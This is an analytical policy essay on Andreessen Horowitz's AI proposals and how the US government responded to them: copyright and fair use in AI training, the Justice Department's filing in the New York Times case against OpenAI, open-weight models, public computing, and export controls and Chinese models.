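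CreativeFuture, a coalition of creative businesses and workers, addressed a16z's filing in October 2025, when OSTP asked for comments on regulatory reform. Its chief executive, Vitale (2025), quoted the firm's preference for "punishing those who cause such harms" over burdening developers because of "what if" scenarios, and called this a familiar way for technology companies to blame their customers. If an image generator produces a studio's cartoon character on request, the user typed the prompt, but the company chose the training data and decided whether to install a filter. Vitale also objected to systems that let developers use a work until its owner complains, because copyright is "an opt-in system".

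The complaint about shifting blame is persuasive for outputs, where the developer can often prevent copying more easily than anyone else. The opt-in principle settles less than Vitale suggests. Copyright normally requires permission first, but fair use is an exception, and the parties dispute whether training falls within it.

The News/Media Alliance (2025), a trade group for news publishers, made a similar case to the same inquiry. It opposed wider copyright exceptions and argued that those in other countries had not increased AI innovation. It also warned that weak enforcement of competition law hurts both publishers and "Little Tech", a term a16z uses.

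### From silence to a position

The July 2025 plan adopted none of a16z's copyright proposals. Georgetown Law observed that it "entirely fails to mention" whether training is fair use, and called the omission a surprising snub to the industry. At the launch, Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every book and article, compared training to a person's reading, and added that China was not paying. His remarks had no legal effect.

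In its March 2026 national framework, the administration stated that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It also encouraged Congress to consider enabling licensing frameworks or collective rights systems, through which owners could negotiate as a group, but suggested that the legislation should not address when or whether developers need a licence. Other recommendations covered protection against unauthorised digital replicas of people. The administration was more open to collective licensing than a16z had been in 2023, when the firm called such schemes administratively impossible, but the difference is limited because the firm was objecting to schemes that would force developers to pay.

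### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026, nearly eighteen months after a16z's submission, the Justice Department filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the lawsuits that The New York Times, other publishers and book authors have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. A federal court in New York is hearing the cases together. The statement urges Judge Sidney Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright law.

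The department made the same claim as a16z about transformation, calling training "extraordinarily transformative". It compared a model to Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. Nobody thinks Didion owed Hemingway royalties on her later books. The comparison fits the act of learning but does not answer Chhabria's concern about scale, because one novelist who has studied Hemingway cannot flood the market for novels.

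The department addressed the amount of copying only in a footnote, where it relied on the Google Books decision rather than a16z's claim that developers copy only what they need. Under that decision, what matters is how much text reaches the public. The Google Books argument is better because it doesn't require anyone to decide how many books a model needs.

The department's longest argument was about market harm. It contended that only outputs substantially similar to a protected work can cause the kind of harm that counts, because copyright protects an author's expression, not a genre. It called Chhabria's use of the dilution theory "deeply flawed". The decision in Ross four weeks later made this position harder to maintain, because Ross lost even though its search engine showed users passages from uncopyrighted court opinions, not Westlaw's headnotes.

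The department also repeated a16z's 2023 argument that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences. It added that the fees would mostly benefit established publishers and act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It dealt with China briefly, mentioning competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". The department took no position on whether licensing was feasible, whereas a16z had called it impossible. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Vivek Shah, chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, which is also suing OpenAI, called the government's argument muddled. The criticism has some merit, since the department predicts harm from a licensing system without saying whether such a system could exist.

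The filing is therefore close to what a16z requested in both form and substance, but this does not show that the request led to it. OpenAI and Google had asked for similar protection in 2025, and Trump had publicly held the same view for more than a year.

The department's filing addressed only the training stage. The department left aside how developers acquired the works and conceded that some outputs may not be fair use. Sag, who largely agreed with the filing, regards separating training from acquisition and outputs as the core of its argument (Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). The filing does not bind the judge. The department told the court that the Copyright Office's more cautious reading of the law deserves no deference, and the same reasoning applies to the department's own reading. Fischer and Flynn's sources said that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office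 and the Patent and Trademark Office.

Stein had not ruled by early November. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. The statutory minimum is normally $750 a work, so damages could exceed $8 billion if all of them qualified. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI now quotes the government's filing in its public campaign, alongside briefs from librarians, law professors and another venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures.

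The judge could also rule differently on training and on ChatGPT's answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It considers training ChatGPT probably fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. The publishers are challenging both practices. A ruling that follows Wikimedia's view would give a16z the legal rule it asked for, but OpenAI would still owe newspapers money. Any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which decided the Google Books case and is not bound by the Third Circuit's ruling in Ross.

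## Open models, public computing and competition with China

Beyond copyright, a16z's argument about China rests on DeepSeek R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed comparably to leading American models at low cost. A Chinese hedge fund backs its developer, DeepSeek. Ramaswamy and colleagues treated R1 as a warning and used it to argue for both light regulation and public help to startups.

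### The lesson of DeepSeek R1

R1 supports the case for lighter regulation only if American rules were holding American developers back. Rampell (2025), a partner at the firm, had made that claim on 31 January in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. He wrote that the Biden administration had tried to limit computing power and bar open-source models, apparently for fear that China would copy them, and that American companies were now hurrying to use or replicate a Chinese model.

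Rampell overstates what Biden did. According to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, Biden's executive order said little about open models, except that they, like other models, needed tests before release if their training exceeded a computing threshold. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, later reviewed open models and advised the government to monitor them without restricting them. Fear of future restrictions may still have discouraged some developers, as a16z has since argued, but nobody has measured how many.

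Rampell says that overregulation in China cut the number of new startups from 51,302 in 2018 to around 260 in 2024. If so, China produced R1 while its startup sector was collapsing, so freedom for startups can hardly explain how China caught up.

Anthropic used the same event to ask for tighter export controls. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's DeepSeek*, its filing concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made weak enough to sell legally in China. The H20 is still very good at generating text, which developers of reasoning models need for reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes many attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones. OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", while Google's filing did not mention DeepSeek.

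Tim Fist argued for export controls at more length in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia chips and American research, and its founder had said that the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". He had a reason to complain about the embargo, since he wanted better chips, but his remark still suggests that the controls had some effect.

R1 can't settle this dispute, because when a company catches up despite an embargo, the embargo may have failed, or it may have slowed a company that would otherwise have overtaken everyone. Fist also argued that the United States still has to compete with controls in place, so a government could accept both Anthropic's conclusion and a16z's.

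### A public institute and training for workers

The most ambitious of a16z's positive requests was a National AI Competitiveness Institute. *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (Perault, 2025), published three days after the firm's summary, explained how it could work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would house it. Startups, researchers and government agencies would use its computers over the internet, and small developers could get help measuring how well their models performed.

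The institute could also hold public data. NASA and the National Institutes of Health produce large datasets, but many are paywalled or in formats that are hard to use. Perault suggested requiring anyone who takes federal research money to publish data in a format suitable for training AI. Perault also proposed regional computing centres, vouchers for commercial cloud services and an expansion of the power grid. Cloud companies, Perault suggested, might have to give startups access before joining major government AI projects.

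Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the institute to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where Marc Andreessen, as a student, helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. They credit the centre with the first web browser, but Tim Berners-Lee had written one earlier at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Mosaic is a good example of a public computing centre producing something valuable that nobody had planned. It is less useful for deciding how much computing a government should buy for startups, because a few programmers could write a browser on ordinary workstations, whereas training a large AI model takes thousands of expensive chips.

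Perault gave no budget for the institute. A modest budget could help universities and startups test and adapt existing models, but it could not fund many attempts to compete with the largest developers. The vouchers would also subsidise the kind of company a16z invests in.

For workers, the firm asked for AI literacy programmes, technical training and support for new jobs such as data labelling. Labellers tag images or grade a model's answers so that the model can learn from them. According to a16z, the Chinese government supports such jobs, which gives Chinese developers an advantage. In Perault's version, the government would support the training, and partner companies would promise to hire people who became proficient.

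The hiring promise is a sensible protection against training people for jobs that don't exist. But building a public programme around labelling is risky, because developers already use AI models to do some of it. Apprenticeship, Perault's other model, looks safer. He reports that 94% of participants find employment on completion, though that figure excludes dropouts.

### The debate over open models

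In its summary, the firm argues that the federal government should continue to support open models because they lower the cost of entering the market and provide transparency. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, April 2026) makes the case more fully.

The argument about cost is the most convincing. A startup can download a model and adapt it to its product without training its own or depending on a larger competitor. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. Customers who need the best closed models would save less.

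Andreessen Horowitz's argument about transparency comes from ordinary software, where flaws are easier to find when more people can read the code. It applies less well to AI, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. But access to the weights lets outside researchers run experiments that a closed provider might not permit.

Ramaswamy and Perault also argue that whoever supplies the models that others build on will influence the values and habits of the whole industry. They report that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that people had downloaded models in Alibaba's Qwen family more than 700 million times. Download counts exaggerate use, because one developer can download the same model repeatedly, but the Chinese lead is too large to dismiss.

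Critics reply that release is irreversible because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied. Skilled users can also remove the safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate that bad actors could repurpose open models for biological attacks. The evidence on cyberattacks is now firmer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The provider of a closed model can watch for such behaviour and suspend the account, but nobody can do that when an attacker runs an open model on a private machine.

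Supporters of open models respond by citing marginal risk, the danger that openness adds to what closed models already pose. NTIA used this test when it advised against restrictions. It is the right test, but the result depends on how capable the models are. When the Commerce Department's export bureau exempted open models from a Biden-era rule, it said that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". Models have improved a lot since then, so Ramaswamy and Perault need newer evidence than these two decisions.

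Open release also helps rivals, because Chinese companies and the Chinese military can download an American model as easily as an American startup can. In a16z's September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Collin McCune agreed with the host that DeepSeek had shown that China already had such technology. That is a good answer for American models that are no better than China's own, but not for a model that is months ahead, because releasing it would give the lead away.

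### What the plan offered

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, discusses open models under their own heading and accepts much of a16z's reasoning. It says that startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, that academic research often requires access to the weights, and that many businesses hold sensitive data they cannot send to an outside vendor. It calls for "leading open models founded on American values" but leaves each developer to decide whether to release its weights.

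The AI Action Plan offered limited practical support for open models. NTIA would convene interested parties to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them. The plan's section on open models included no money for building them, and most of its other recommendations concerned access to computing power.

The submission's main proposal for startups was a better financial market for computing power. A company that needs a lot of it often has to sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers. In a spot market it could buy capacity for immediate use, and in a forward market it could fix the price of capacity for a later date, as buyers of oil or wheat do. This would help a startup that needs a thousand chips for two weeks but cannot commit to two years. A startup that cannot afford even the two weeks would need other help, such as vouchers or a public institute.

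The administration offered academics more direct help, proposing to expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot through partnerships with technology companies and lay the foundations for a permanent operation. It described the operation's users as "researchers and educators", whereas a16z wanted public computing for startups too. The proposal was closer to that of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, which had asked the government to formalise NAIRR in the same consultation.

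The plan did not include a National AI Competitiveness Institute. Several of its intended functions appeared separately, under different agencies:

- The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would invest in testbeds where researchers could try out new systems.
- NIST would publish guidance on evaluating models, although the guidance was for federal agencies.
- Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the non-sensitive datasets that their AI models used, which comes close to Perault's data proposal.

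Perault said on the September podcast that the plan contained the idea of a central federal resource to lower startups' costs, which is a generous reading of the NAIRR passage. In April 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault still listed the institute as one of their proposals, so the firm evidently did not think NAIRR had replaced it.

The administration went beyond a16z's summary in some of its measures for workers. It told agencies to prioritise AI skills in existing education and training programmes, and it proposed a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs. The department would also use available discretionary money to fund rapid retraining for people who lose work to AI. Perault called the retraining and monitoring measures "incredibly compelling". But the plan had no programme for data labellers, and its apprenticeships were for the electricians and technicians who build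 and maintain data centres. Perault had wanted to adapt apprenticeships to careers in AI itself.

### Export controls and Chinese models

The administration also accepted Anthropic's conclusion from DeepSeek. It recommended exploring features that verify a chip's location, closer monitoring of countries through which chips might reach China, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. If allies supplied what the United States would not, Washington could use tariffs against them. The Commerce Department would help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries. An analyst quoted by WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, described the result as more open to AI exports in general but stricter about enforcing the existing limits on chips.

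The firm has said little about chips. McCune said on the podcast that it had spent most of its time on the regulation of models and their use, and much less on export controls. McCune supported restrictions on American investment in Chinese companies and did not want China's military to have powerful American technology, but worried that controls on models might accidentally prohibit American developers from publishing open ones. McCune also argued that the more America restricts its products, the more of the world market China will take.

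In April 2026 the firm asked the government to preserve open-source software's traditional exemption from export rules. Ramaswamy and Perault argued that open-source developers cannot control who uses their products abroad. This is true once a developer has published a model, but critics of open release cite that loss of control as the reason for the government to intervene before publication.

Under the plan, CAISI, the federal evaluation centre, would test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These tests address Rampell's worry that the maker of a model decides how it answers a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre. CAISI would also look for hidden backdoors and measure how widely Americans had adopted foreign systems. An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can keep its data out of China and retrain the model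 to answer differently, but a well-hidden backdoor would be harder to find and remove.

### Open models in December 2026

In October 2025 Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, told Fortune (2025) that the West would make a comeback in open models, and gave the Action Plan some of the credit. OpenAI had released two open-weight models in August, within weeks of the plan. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in March that they were coming, after admitting that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Competition from DeepSeek therefore explains their release better than the plan does.

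On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model still trailed the best Chinese one by almost three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models had taken to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. The leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

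Other measurements give a somewhat larger gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to. Raschka's figures may therefore make open models look better than they are, but that alone would not erase China's lead over America in open models.

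Price adds to the pressure on American developers. At its launch in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only model ahead of it on one widely used index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had already alarmed officials in Washington in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that they were considering procurement limits, security warnings and other ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Axios reporting, adds that the administration had weighed several such measures in 2025. One would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for incidents. Officials who feared overregulation blocked those measures,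 but some of those officials had since left. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and OSTP also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

All these reports describe discussions rather than decisions. A ban would be difficult to enforce because anyone can download the weights, as Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

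Kimi K3 also renewed the debate over what China's success in AI shows. A White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and had trained K3 on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official is right, K3 is a reason to enforce export controls better, but little evidence about whether American startups are overregulated.

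Days after the reports of a possible ban, Huang promoted an open letter in favour of open weights. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, says in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that more than 200 organisations signed, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also opposed a ban but did not sign. It wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

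Ramaswamy and Perault had urged policymakers in April not to ban the development or use of open-source tools, and made no exception for Chinese ones. That fits the interests of Little Tech, since many startups build on Chinese models because they are cheap. But in the short term, helping startups conflicts with a16z's aim of ending China's lead, because the models that best serve American startups today are strengthening that lead.
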